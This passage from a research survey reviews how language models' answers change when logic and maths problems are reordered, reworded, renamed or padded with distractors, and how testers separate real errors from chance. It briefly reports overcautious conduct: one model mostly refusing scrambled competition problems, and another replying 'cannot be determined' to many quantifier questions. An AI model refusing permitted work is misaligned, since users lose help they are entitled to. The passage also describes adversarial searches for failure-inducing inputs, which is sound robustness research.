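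More recent models are still somewhat sensitive to order, but reordering doesn't always make them perform worse. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the clues lowered the accuracy of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, from 42.5% to 35.8% on puzzles about family relationships. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that clause order affected results in every type of problem it tested, and that shuffling the clauses improved results in one type. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most of the models less likely to commit fallacies that are common in people.

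Jiang and Zhai measured the effects of order and wording separately, and compared both with how often a model repeats its answer to an identical prompt. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the two answers agreed.

| Second prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 96.4 | 93.7 |
| Sentences in a new order | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| Every comparison reworded, such as "Bob is behind Amy" | 80.2 | 81.4 |

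Reordering lowered agreement by only 3 to 4 percentage points beyond the models' ordinary variation, and rewording lowered it by 12 to 16. In LGMT's results, too, reordering produced fewer violations than most rewriting did. But in Jiang and Zhai's questions, the person at the front appears in only one comparison, so a model can find the answer in a single sentence without following the whole chain. Order probably matters more when a model has to combine many rules, as in Chen and colleagues' proofs.

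### Newer models

All six models in LGMT now have successors, but Zhou, Fang and Zheng still reported results for the same six in October 2026. The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.4, and there appear to be no comparable results for models released in late 2026.

In Gu and Chen's test, a model must correctly answer an original question and four related versions. One version is the opposite question, so its correct answer is reversed. The other three have the same answer as the original. The table shows results, as percentages, for 350 sets of questions.

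| Model | Original question correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

o4-mini gave contradictory answers on 22% of LGMT's pairs but got all five versions right in 96.9% of Gu and Chen's sets. The violation rate therefore depends heavily on the problems. Gu and Chen's problems are short and come from templates. LGMT's are harder for o4-mini, which got only about 70% of the source problems right.

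High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's score in three of the seven question categories, including stacked negation, and left it unchanged in three others. But on questions about "all" and "some", the share of sets with all five answers correct fell from 92% to 20%. GPT-5.4 replied "cannot be determined" to 119 of these 250 questions. Gu and Chen counted every such reply as an error and attribute these replies to excessive caution. But the reply would be defensible for any question that moves from "all" to "some" without stating that the things described exist. In first-order logic, "all unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, but "some unicorns are white" is false. In the other six categories combined, GPT-5.4 got all five versions right in 97.7% of sets with high reasoning effort and 85.7% without reasoning.

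On Jiang and Zhai's problems with up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4's answers to the original and reworded versions agreed 79.2% of the time without reasoning, 96.0% with low reasoning effort and 99.4% with high effort. With 2,048 people and high effort, it answered 94% of the original questions correctly but only 65% of the reworded ones. Jiang and Zhai used a different method to choose which comparisons to reword in these longest problems, so length may not be the only reason agreement fell. But length alone cannot explain the 29-point gap, because the original and reworded versions described the same number of people.

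## Do irrelevant details and changed names or numbers mislead language models in mathematics?

Rewriting a logic problem to test a model requires correct formulas, which data sets such as FOLIO often lack. For a mathematical word problem, testers can write a template that includes the formula for the answer. The story and calculation stay fixed while the names and numbers change, so one template produces many versions of the problem along with their answers.

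### One problem, three changes

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print a template from a data set called GSM-Symbolic. A cook peels N₁ items of food a minute and sautés N₂ items in T minutes. The question is how many minutes it takes to peel and sauté M items, and the answer is

M / N₁ + (M / N₂) × T

Both N₁ and N₂ must divide M exactly, so every batch is full. The printed ranges still allow 2,096 sets of numbers, before any change of name or food. Here is one version with three changes:

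| Version | Problem | Answer (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sophia can peel 6 shrimps a minute and sauté 30 in 10 minutes. How long will it take her to peel and sauté 90? | 15 + 3 × 10 = 45 |
| New names | Claire does the same with onions | 45 |
| New numbers | Sophia peels 12 a minute, sautés 45 in 17 minutes and needs 180 | 15 + 4 × 17 = 83 |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of Sophia's 90 shrimps are slightly smaller than the rest | 45 |

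A model that subtracts the five small shrimps would answer 42.5 minutes and violate the relation. When the numbers change, the formula gives the new correct answer, but the problem can also become harder, since 4 × 17 takes more work than 3 × 10.

### Early tests and a statistical objection

According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), researchers have built altered versions of mathematics benchmarks since at least 2021. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence at a time to school word problems. Of the problems a model had solved with a standard prompt, it consistently solved no more than 18% across all the kinds of added sentence.

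Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school problems, into templates and generating 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original questions. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when they added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that many of the drops seen with new names and numbers were too small to distinguish from chance. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions will usually score between about 72% and 88%, so a fall of two or three points is weak evidence that the changes mattered. They also noted that some templates used larger numbers than the original questions. Neither chance nor larger numbers can explain a drop of 65% after a clause is added.

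### Harder numbers or a brittle model?

Tests like GSM-Symbolic draw versions at random. Mondorf and colleagues instead searched each template for the versions most likely to make a model fail. They first collected 200 correct responses to other versions of the same template. For each response, they averaged the model's internal activity at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, which gives a list of numbers H. They then measured how far a new response lies from the correct ones:

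distance = (H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ)

Here μ is the average of the 200 lists and Σ describes how they vary, so a deviation adds more to the distance in a direction where correct responses hardly differ. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong response had a greater distance than a correct one 80% of the time. The search changes one name or number at a time and keeps the versions with the greatest distances.

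This search lowered accuracy by up to five times as much as random sampling did. Mondorf and colleagues interpret this as evidence of brittleness, but some versions may just involve harder arithmetic. On one template, Qwen-2.5-7B's responses typically contained small calculation errors at medium distances and often went badly wrong only at the largest distances. A tester could separate the two causes by also giving the model the bare calculation, such as 180/12 + (180/45) × 17. If the model gets that right and the word problem wrong, the arithmetic isn't what caused the error. All seven models in the study were older and had no special training in reasoning.

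Other changes make the original method useless. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang et al. (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. They made a simple version of each, which the original method still solves, and a hard version, which it doesn't. On the hard versions, accuracy fell by 16.49% for o1-mini and 12.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both early reasoning models. Huang et al. report that models sometimes applied a familiar method without checking whether it still fitted, and did so more when the prompt included the original problem as an example. The drop in accuracy reflects both this error and the greater difficulty of the new problems.

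### Competition problems in new settings

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, separated the two kinds of change. They made five new versions of each of the 1,051 problems set from 1938 to 2024 in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students. Four versions only rename the variables, using descriptive words, unrelated words, misleading words or random letters. The fifth moves the problem to a new setting, which changes the answer but should leave the plan of the proof the same.

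One problem concerns a buoy made of a cylinder with a cone at each end. The solver must find the proportions that give the greatest volume for a fixed surface area. In the misleading version, the variable for the volume is called "surfacearea". In the new setting, the buoy has only one cone, which is half as high.

Across the 18 models Hao and colleagues tested, the most harmful kind of renaming lowered accuracy by a median of 2.1 percentage points, and the new settings lowered it by 10.3. With the new settings, o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%, and Grok 4 from 60.1% to 45.5%. The strongest models also lost much more from new settings than from new names.

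Hao and colleagues conclude that applying a plan in a new setting is the main remaining weakness. But the buoy example suggests that some rewrites are also harder to solve. Both versions take the same five steps, but the algebra is messier in the second. The original answer is a ratio of 2√5/5, while the new one is the root of a cubic equation, about 1.552.

Many individual results also changed after renaming, even though accuracy fell only slightly. Of the problems a model had solved in their original form, it failed a median of 40% after renaming and 70% in the new settings. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 original problems, fails 20 of those after renaming, and still solves 48 renamed problems in total. It has solved 30 problems in both versions, for a consistent accuracy of 30%, and 18 only after renaming. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of these changes are probably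 random.

### Memorised answers

A model may also do well on a published benchmark because its training data included the answers. Renaming is a weak test for this, since a model that recognises the problem can still recall the right answer. New numbers and settings make the remembered answer wrong. Hao and colleagues found small drops after renaming and larger ones in new settings. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would harder problems or a failure to adapt the plan.

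Hao and colleagues took most of the problems set before 2017 from scanned books, and argue that few accurate digital copies could have reached the training data. This makes word-for-word recall less likely, though the training data may still include discussions of well-known problems. The risk of recall is greater for recent contests whose problems are freely available online. *VAR-MATH* (2025) created several versions of each problem it took from two American school competitions, AMC and AIME. Models tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, did substantially worse on the new versions.

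Unpublished problems allow a cleaner comparison because the model can't have memorised their answers. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which half the problems are new. Entrants must predict from a model's internal activity whether it will still solve a problem after various changes. The organisers plan to report results separately for published and unpublished problems. If models lose as much accuracy on the unpublished problems as on the published ones, memorised answers can't be the main reason for the loss.

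They also give some early examples. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one geometry problem fell from 100% to 60% after rephrasing. Qwen3.5's accuracy on another problem fell from 60% to 20% after either renaming or an added distractor. On a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors were added. These are selected cases, not averages. All the figures are multiples of 10%, so each may be based on as few as ten attempts, and chance could explain part of any one drop.

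A template for a difficult problem can contain an error. In the geometry problem, the answer is m + n, where m/n is the length of a line segment as a fraction in lowest terms. The printed program calculates the length from the triangle's three sides, then rounds it to the nearest fraction with a denominator below 1,000. Sides of BC = 101, CA = 120 and AB = 40 satisfy the template's stated constraints, but the exact length has a denominator of 448,709. The program would therefore return a wrong answer, and a model that solved the problem correctly would fail the test. The organisers would have to exclude such triangles or calculate with exact fractions.

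In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude could not have memorised the proof, so it is evidence of the model's peak ability, but it doesn't show whether Claude's performance holds when a problem is reworded.

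### Scrambled competition problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. The mildest change puts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the letters of every word, alternate the words of two problems, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompts explain how to undo every change except "not not".

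GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Two open models fell much further, Qwen3-30B by 47% and Nemotron-7B by 53%. Claude 4.6 Opus fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, so the drop is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

Much of the open models' loss of accuracy probably came from decoding the text. All the models did relatively well on problems with substituted words. When the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3 solved 16%. When it ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which a vertical layout breaks up. Responses also counted as wrong if they reached 32,000 tokens, so a model that used many tokens on decoding had fewer left to solve the problem.

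Golikov and colleagues ran a second experiment that required no decoding. They gave models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last, so the earlier problems and the model's own solutions to them acted as distractors. Every open model they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem, while the closed models were less affected. In the open models whose internal activity they examined, the middle and later layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. This fits the idea that old reasoning interferes with new reasoning, but doesn't prove it, because nobody tested whether blocking that attention restores accuracy.

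### Distractors and the length of the reasoning

Irrelevant details can also mislead models in much easier mathematics, especially when the details contain numbers. *BanglaMATH* (2025) used problems in Bangla for pupils in grades 6 to 8 and inserted up to four irrelevant details, each with one number. Two details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

*DAGGER* (2026), which also used Bangla problems, compared standard models with models trained to reason at length. The worst-affected standard model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one data set. The reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points and used about 5.2 times as many tokens as the standard ones. Quantities belonging to someone or something else caused the largest drops. An example in the shrimp problem would be how fast Sophia's brother peels. Both studies used a language with relatively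 little training data, so the drops may be smaller in English.

Distractors can make a model's reasoning shorter as well as less accurate. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred tokens of distracting text could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and that longer inputs shortened it by 50%. The researchers also ran each of 30 olympiad problems 50 times with a long added text and 50 times without it. Accuracy fell mostly on problems of medium and high difficulty. Because each version was run 50 times, random variation between answers is a much less likely explanation for the drop than in the Putnam test.

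*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found the opposite effect on reasoning length in tests that were not limited to mathematics. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they became. Longer distractors did not lead to longer responses, so the extra reasoning probably came from models treating similar text as useful. Both results may hold if models reason longer about distractors that look relevant but cut their reasoning short when the prompt contains a lot of other text. Either way, a change in reasoning length alone doesn't show whether the model has ignored the distractor.

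### Do equivalent wordings produce the same reasoning?

Comparing only final answers would miss differences in the reasoning behind two correct answers. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by de Curtò and de Zarzà that compared the steps in models' solutions to reworded mathematics and science problems. The study found that a model's overall accuracy was a poor indicator of the quality of its steps.

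De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) later used a similar method in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*. They gave seven open models 19 problems from mathematics, the sciences and economics, each in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, with the facts reordered, longer, shorter, as an exam question, as a business problem, and with a contrasting scenario added.

De Zarzà and colleagues scored each solution by its cosine similarity to a reference solution, after a small language model had turned each into a list of 384 numbers. They counted a response as stable if this score changed by less than 0.05. They also compared the reasoning for the original problem with the reasoning for each new version.

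| Model | Average score | Stable responses (%) | Similarity of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 79.6 | 0.914 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 69.7 | 0.891 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1 | 0.878 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 67.1 | 0.783 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5 | 0.772 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7 | 0.832 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0 | 0.527 |

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that smaller models can be more stable than larger ones. This is true of the two Qwen3 models, but the larger gpt-oss model was far more stable than the smaller one on both measures in the table. The larger Hermes model also gave more stable responses than the smaller one, although its scores changed more on average.

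None of these measures checks whether an answer is right. A wrong answer can be almost identical in wording to a right one, as with "The total is 45 minutes" and "The total is 54 minutes", and two correct proofs may share few words. Every stability rate matches a whole number of responses out of 152 (19 × 8), so the rates appear to include the unchanged versions, as well as the versions with a contrasting scenario, which don't strictly preserve the meaning. Each model answered each version once, in at most 1,024 tokens, a limit that probably cut off many of DeepSeek-R1's long solutions.

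Hao and colleagues marked models' solutions to Putnam problems as right or wrong and compared their reasoning. After renaming, the wrong solutions shared fewer words with the same model's earlier correct solution than the right ones did. The average gap was 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 when they used an expert's solution instead. Failures after renaming therefore tend to begin with, or at least accompany, a departure from an approach that had worked for the same model.

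They then tried to repair the failures by giving four models the start of a solution, up to the first equation. On the renamed problems, the start of an expert's solution led to success in 90 cases where the model failed again without it, and to failure in 28 where the model succeeded without it. Between 55% and 60% of the failures remained. The start of the model's own earlier solution made no clear difference. An expert's opening might also help with unchanged problems that a model had failed by chance, and running the same experiment on those would show whether the benefit is related to renaming.

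## How many reported violations are real errors of the model?

Some violations are not errors, and some errors have causes other than the change to the input. Cho and colleagues provide the most data on both points, because they ran the same relations on several tasks and then examined a sample of the violations by hand.

### More than half a million tests

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers to compile their catalogue of 191 relations, and built 36 of these into a tool called LLMorph. They used it to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which newer models have since replaced. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence followed from another, scored the sentiment of film reviews, and named the relationship between two people or things in a text. Each task had 1,000 source inputs. The experiment covered 561,267 test groups, each consisting of a source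 input and its follow-up.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports a violation by GPT-4o. The prompt asked which geological features glaciers form and told the model to use only the given passage, which states that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque. GPT-4o first answered "unknown", then answered "cirque" after LLMorph added random spaces to the text. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage doesn't state this, so "unknown" was correct and the violation was a real error.

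The violation rate averaged 18% over the 36 relations and ranged from 0% to 80%. It was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. Because the data sets had labels, Cho and colleagues could also check whether each source answer was right. The table gives percentages of test groups.

| Task | Violation rate | Relation held, source right | Relation held, source wrong | Violation, source right | Violation, source wrong |
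|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 12 | 67 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| Whether a sentence follows | 17 | 59 | 23 | 13 | 6 |
| Sentiment | 25 | 59 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| Naming a relationship | 32 | 9 | 57 | 4 | 30 |
| All tasks | 18 | 53 | 27 | 11 | 10 |

The last four figures in the bottom row are approximate averages over several breakdowns of the results, so they don't match the 18% exactly.

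The source answer was wrong in about 37% of all groups, but the relation still held in most of these (about 27% of all groups). A model that misunderstands a passage, for example, will often misunderstand a paraphrase of it in the same way. The relations therefore exposed only about a quarter of the wrong source answers, and only one in eight for questions about a passage.

The 27% probably includes some answers that were not wrong. In the relationship task, 87% of the source answers did not match their labels, but each label names only one relationship. Cho and colleagues point out that David Bowie could be either the singer or the author of "Space Oddity". A model that gives the unlisted answer both times satisfies the metamorphic relation, but its answers still count as wrong.

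In another 11% of groups, the source answer was right but the relation was violated. Cho and colleagues present these as faults that ordinary testing with labels misses, but they compared the label only with the source answer. If a transformation preserves the correct answer, the same label applies to the follow-up input, so a tester with labels could find most of these errors too. The additional inputs exposed the errors, and the relation is indispensable only where there are no labels.

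### Checking violations by hand

Cho and colleagues randomly sampled up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation. Three of the researchers divided the resulting 967 violations (elsewhere given as 937) among themselves and judged 62% to be real errors. Because a relation with a few violations counts as much in this sample as one with thousands, 62% is not an estimate for all the violations in the experiment. The researchers don't report how often two judges agreed on the same case.

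The other 38% were false reports of several kinds. The examples in the second and third rows are invented.

| Cause of the false report | Example |
|---|---|
| The transformation changes too much | "What is the capital of Chile?" becomes "What is the apitpul of Chile?" |
| The transformation changes too little | A rule requires a new answer after keywords are replaced, but the replaced words have no bearing on the answer |
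| The comparison misses that two answers mean the same | "Unknown" and "The passage doesn't mention this" |
| Both answers are acceptable | Charles II is the "son" and the "successor" of Charles I |
| The relation makes no sense for this input | One case, after a change of tense |
| Other | The model returns an empty answer |

Faulty transformations were the most common cause. The misspelling of "capital" destroys the word, so a model that replies "unknown" has a good excuse.

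How often faulty comparisons caused false reports depended on the task. For free-form answers, LLMorph treats two texts as equivalent if their cosine similarity is above 0.8. This often failed to match different ways of saying that the answer is unknown, which accounted for 31% of the false reports in question answering. In the relationship task, 24% of the false reports came from pairs of different answers that were both acceptable. Judging whether one sentence follows from another didn't have this problem, because the task allows only three fixed answers, which a program can compare exactly.

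Cho and colleagues report that the share of reported violations that were false ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, compared with 0% to 57% in earlier studies of language software. In *From Untestable to Testable*, a column about the experiment, Terragni (2026) concludes that large language models make the problem of false reports neither worse nor better. A tester can reduce false reports by controlling the meaning of the inputs more tightly, as in LGMT. Its audit found few false reports but did not check the source formulas. Without such control, most reports can be false, as with the synonym attacks on RuleTakers in the LAVA study.

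### Automatic filters

Checking by hand is slow, so some researchers filter the altered inputs automatically. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models that classify film reviews, news articles and software reports. One attack deleted the word that most influenced the model's decision. On film reviews, 17.57% of these deletions changed DistilBERT's classification. The figure fell to 1.71% after a filter removed edits that seemed to change the meaning or make the text unnatural.

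The filter's meaning check uses another model to estimate whether each version of the text implies the other. People judged that 95% of the edits it accepted kept the correct label. But they also approved 66 of the 108 edits it rejected, so the true failure rate may be well above 1.71%.

The filter can also accept a bad edit. In one of Chen and Besenk's illustrations, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The edited sentence scores well enough to pass both parts of the filter, but a reader could reasonably call the original positive and the edited one negative. A model that did the same would appear to have failed the test.

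### Does a repeated failure mean a real error?

Cho and colleagues also reran all 99,099 groups that had produced a violation, nine times each. Counting the original run, 62% of the groups failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. About 8% failed only in the original run.

They conclude that the violations are not due to chance. This is convincing for groups that failed every time, at least when there are only two possible answers. If a model guessed "yes" or "no" at random, its two answers would differ half the time, and the chance of nine more failures in a row would be about 0.2%. The groups that failed in five runs or fewer are much harder to interpret.

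Repeating a test also doesn't separate real errors from false reports. Among the violations that people had checked, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false reports occurred in all ten runs, as did 46% of the false reports from faulty transformations. This makes sense, since a garbled question, such as one about the "apitpul" of Chile, stays the same in every run. False reports from faulty comparisons were less stable, because the model sometimes worded both answers alike.

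### How much disagreement chance can produce

A violation can be a real error and still have nothing to do with the transformation. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p each time, independently of its other attempts. Two runs on the same input disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so the probability of disagreement is

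2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.86, this is 24%. A tester who changed nothing could therefore report a violation rate as high as many of those found with LGMT.

Accuracy alone does not show how much a model's answers vary between runs. If the runs are independent, a model with 86% accuracy on yes-or-no questions can have a disagreement rate anywhere from 0% to 24%. The rate is 0% if the model always gets the same 86 of 100 questions right and the other 14 wrong.

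The way to find out is a control in which the model receives the source input twice, unchanged. If it answers the follow-up input correctly with probability r, the violation rate is

p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)

When p and r are both 0.86, the transformation has no effect and the violation rate is 24%, the same as in the control. If the transformation lowers r to 0.70, the violation rate rises to 36%. Only the additional 12 percentage points are evidence that the transformation has an effect.

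### Studies that repeated the same question

Zheng and colleagues note that studies often run each test only once or a few times, which may be too few to tell a defect from ordinary variation. They recommend repeating each group and testing whether the difference is statistically significant.

Cho and colleagues seem to have run the control without discussing it. Judging by its number in their catalogue, one of their 36 relations leaves the input unchanged and requires the same answer both times. Its violation rate was 10% over 11,206 groups.

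| Change to the input | Violation rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Capitalise the text | 10 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | 11 |
| Add spaces | 12 |
| Insert words | 17 |
| Paraphrase | 17 |
| Misspell a word | 20 |

Some of the 10% must be false reports, because the comparison of outputs can be wrong even when the transformation cannot introduce an error. Still, the result suggests that more than half of the average 18% violation rate could have appeared without any change to the inputs. Capitals and irrelevant sentences hardly raised the rate, while misspellings doubled it.

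Most of these rates are not strictly comparable with the control. LLMorph could change the passage, the question or both, which gave more weight to question answering, where violations were rarer. The true effects of capitals and irrelevant sentences may therefore be larger than the differences in the table. Inserting words is the fairest comparison because it covered the same four tasks as the control and almost the same number of groups. It raised the violation rate from 10% to 17%.

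Jiang and Zhai's test, which used problems about people standing in a line, had a clearer control. GPT-4.1 gave contradictory answers far less often to identical prompts than to reworded ones, so random variation explains only a small part of its inconsistency on reworded prompts.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) tests a relation between probabilities. Three small open models estimated how likely a claim was, such as "the token is red", after seeing an earlier estimate and the estimates of other simulated people. The models then estimated the probability of the only alternative, "the token is blue", with every probability p in the prompt replaced by 1 − p. The two answers should add up to 1.

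Imel and Qi drew 80 answers to each version for six such situations and averaged them, which removes most of the random variation. When Llama-3.2-3B also saw evidence of the true outcome, the sum of its averaged answers differed from 1 by 0.168, compared with 0.184 for pairs of single answers, so nearly all of the inconsistency was systematic. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer in all 80 draws when it saw the evidence, so averaging did not reduce its inconsistency.

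Newer models also vary when they receive the same question again. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of computer security advice, reports how consistently five models answered 270 prompts over ten runs. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of the prompts consistently, Claude 4.7 92.2% and Qwen 3 89.6%. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude once answered that HTTPS guarantees two things and once that it guarantees only encryption, and both answers received high marks for quality.

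### Does greedy decoding solve the problem?

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). In theory, identical inputs then produce identical outputs, so any difference between the outputs for the original and changed inputs must come from the change.

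In practice, this is nearly true for short, structured outputs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that required calling the right software functions with the right values. At temperature 0, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks switched between pass and fail at least once in ten identical runs.

The same experiment included four harmless changes to the prompt, such as adding labels around the request. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.5 Flash gave different results on about 3% to 4% of tasks when two prompts were worded differently, and on about 1% when they were identical. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 0.3% to 1.7% for different wordings and about 1% for identical ones, so wording had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues needed the repeated runs to tell these two cases apart.

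Longer outputs are less predictable. According to *GYROval* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly alter the calculations. When the lab used software that prevents this, all 1,000 texts were identical. Different texts may still contain the same answer, so the number of different texts does not directly give a violation rate.

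*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also counted different texts, comparing repeated prompts with altered ones at temperature 0. GPT-4o-mini produced a distinct text in about 24% of runs with identical prompts and 57% with altered ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%.

Greedy decoding is also unavailable for some reasoning models, as *M-GATE* (2026) points out. Repeated runs vary most in these models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues used temperature 0 for four of the models they tested with LGMT but could not set it for o4-mini or DeepSeek Reasoner. DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest violation rate of the six, and without a control it is impossible to tell how much of that rate was due to chance.

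Even perfect greedy decoding, which removes chance variation, can make a tiny shift in probability look like a complete reversal. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% before a harmless change and 49% after it. With greedy decoding, the answer flips every time. With random draws, the model would disagree with itself about half the time on either input, and a control would show that the change had almost no effect. A tester with access to the probabilities can avoid both chance variation and exaggerated shifts by reporting how far the probabilities moved.

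Some sensitivity to small edits remains even without random sampling. *perturber* (2026) describes tests in which a program ranked the options of multiple-choice science questions by the probability the model gave them, so the model sampled no text. A doubled space or a typo still turned some right answers wrong. Replacing words with easily confused ones changed about 50 answers in each model, but accuracy hardly changed because the edits corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. These swaps can alter a question's meaning, so some of the changed answers may be justified.

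### Do people make the same mistakes?

If people failed as often as models on the same pairs, the violations would still be errors, but they would be poor evidence of a weakness specific to neural networks.

The most direct comparison between human readers and models comes from Jia and Liang, who added a randomly chosen misleading sentence to Wikipedia paragraphs. The humans' F1 score fell by about 3 points, while the models' average fell by about 28. Those models date from 2017 or earlier, and the gap may be much smaller for current ones.

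The human test of rearranged CLEVR scenes is weaker evidence. People usually recognised that the answer had stayed the same, but they were comparing the two pictures, which is easier than answering the question about each picture on separate occasions without knowing that the pictures are related.

There is little human data to compare with models' results on equivalent restatements. Zhou and colleagues tested only language models with LGMT, so nobody knows how often people would change their verdict when "or five times five equals one" follows a conclusion. Believable conclusions mislead both people and language models. But Imel and Qi also cite a 2024 study by Tjuatja and colleagues in which models responded differently from people to survey questions worded to invite agreement. People and models could therefore have similar overall failure rates but make different kinds of mistakes.

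A fair comparison would give people and models the same source and follow-up inputs, with enough other questions in between that people don't recognise the pair. It would also need the repeat control for both, where the same input is given twice, since people don't always give the same answer either.

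## Can models be trained to respect the relations?

A tester who finds violations can add the failed inputs and their correct answers to the training data, as Gaskell and colleagues did with LAVA's edits. Training can also penalise sets of answers that violate the relation, even when the correct answers are unknown. Minervini and Riedel (2018) did this in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* for natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences are logically related.

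### Five rules for pairs of sentences

In this task, a model labels a premise as entailing a hypothesis, contradicting it, or being neutral towards it. Minervini and Riedel wrote five rules that correct labels must obey.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ent(A, A) | Every sentence entails itself |
| 2 | con(A, B) ⇒ con(B, A) | If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A |
| 3 | ent(A, B) ⇒ ¬con(B, A) | If A entails B, then B doesn't contradict A |
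| 4 | neu(A, B) ⇒ ¬con(B, A) | If A is neutral towards B, then B doesn't contradict A |
| 5 | ent(A, B) ∧ ent(B, C) ⇒ ent(A, C) | If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C |

They trained three networks, cBiLSTM, DAM and ESIM, on SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 labelled sentence pairs. They then counted how often each network broke the first four rules on the same sentences. The table gives violations as a percentage of the cases where the rule applied.

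| Network | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 23.8 | 46.2 | 12.3 | 18.9 |
| DAM | 0.1 | 16.7 | 5.9 | 16.3 |
| ESIM | 1.0 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |

Rules 2, 3 and 4 together cover every pair in which a network predicts a contradiction in one order but not the other. Their published counts add up to 25% of pairs for cBiLSTM, 13% for DAM and 7.5% for ESIM.

### From a broken rule to a training signal

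Gradient descent needs to know how badly a network breaks a rule, not just whether it does. Minervini and Riedel therefore defined an inconsistency loss:

J_I(S) = max(0, p(body) − p(head))

S is a set of sentences, the body is the "if" part of a rule, and the head is the "then" part. The loss is zero when the network assigns the head a probability at least as high as the body's.

To illustrate rule 2 with invented probabilities, let A be "The cat is asleep" and B be "The cat is chasing a mouse". Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.90 that A contradicts B, but only 0.25 that B contradicts A. The loss is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Raising the second probability to 0.90 would reduce the loss to zero, but so would lowering the first to 0.25, which would make the network wrong in both directions.

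The body of Rule 5 has two conditions, and its probability is the smaller of their two probabilities. If the network gives 0.9 and 0.8 to the two entailments in the body and 0.5 to the one in the head, the loss is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

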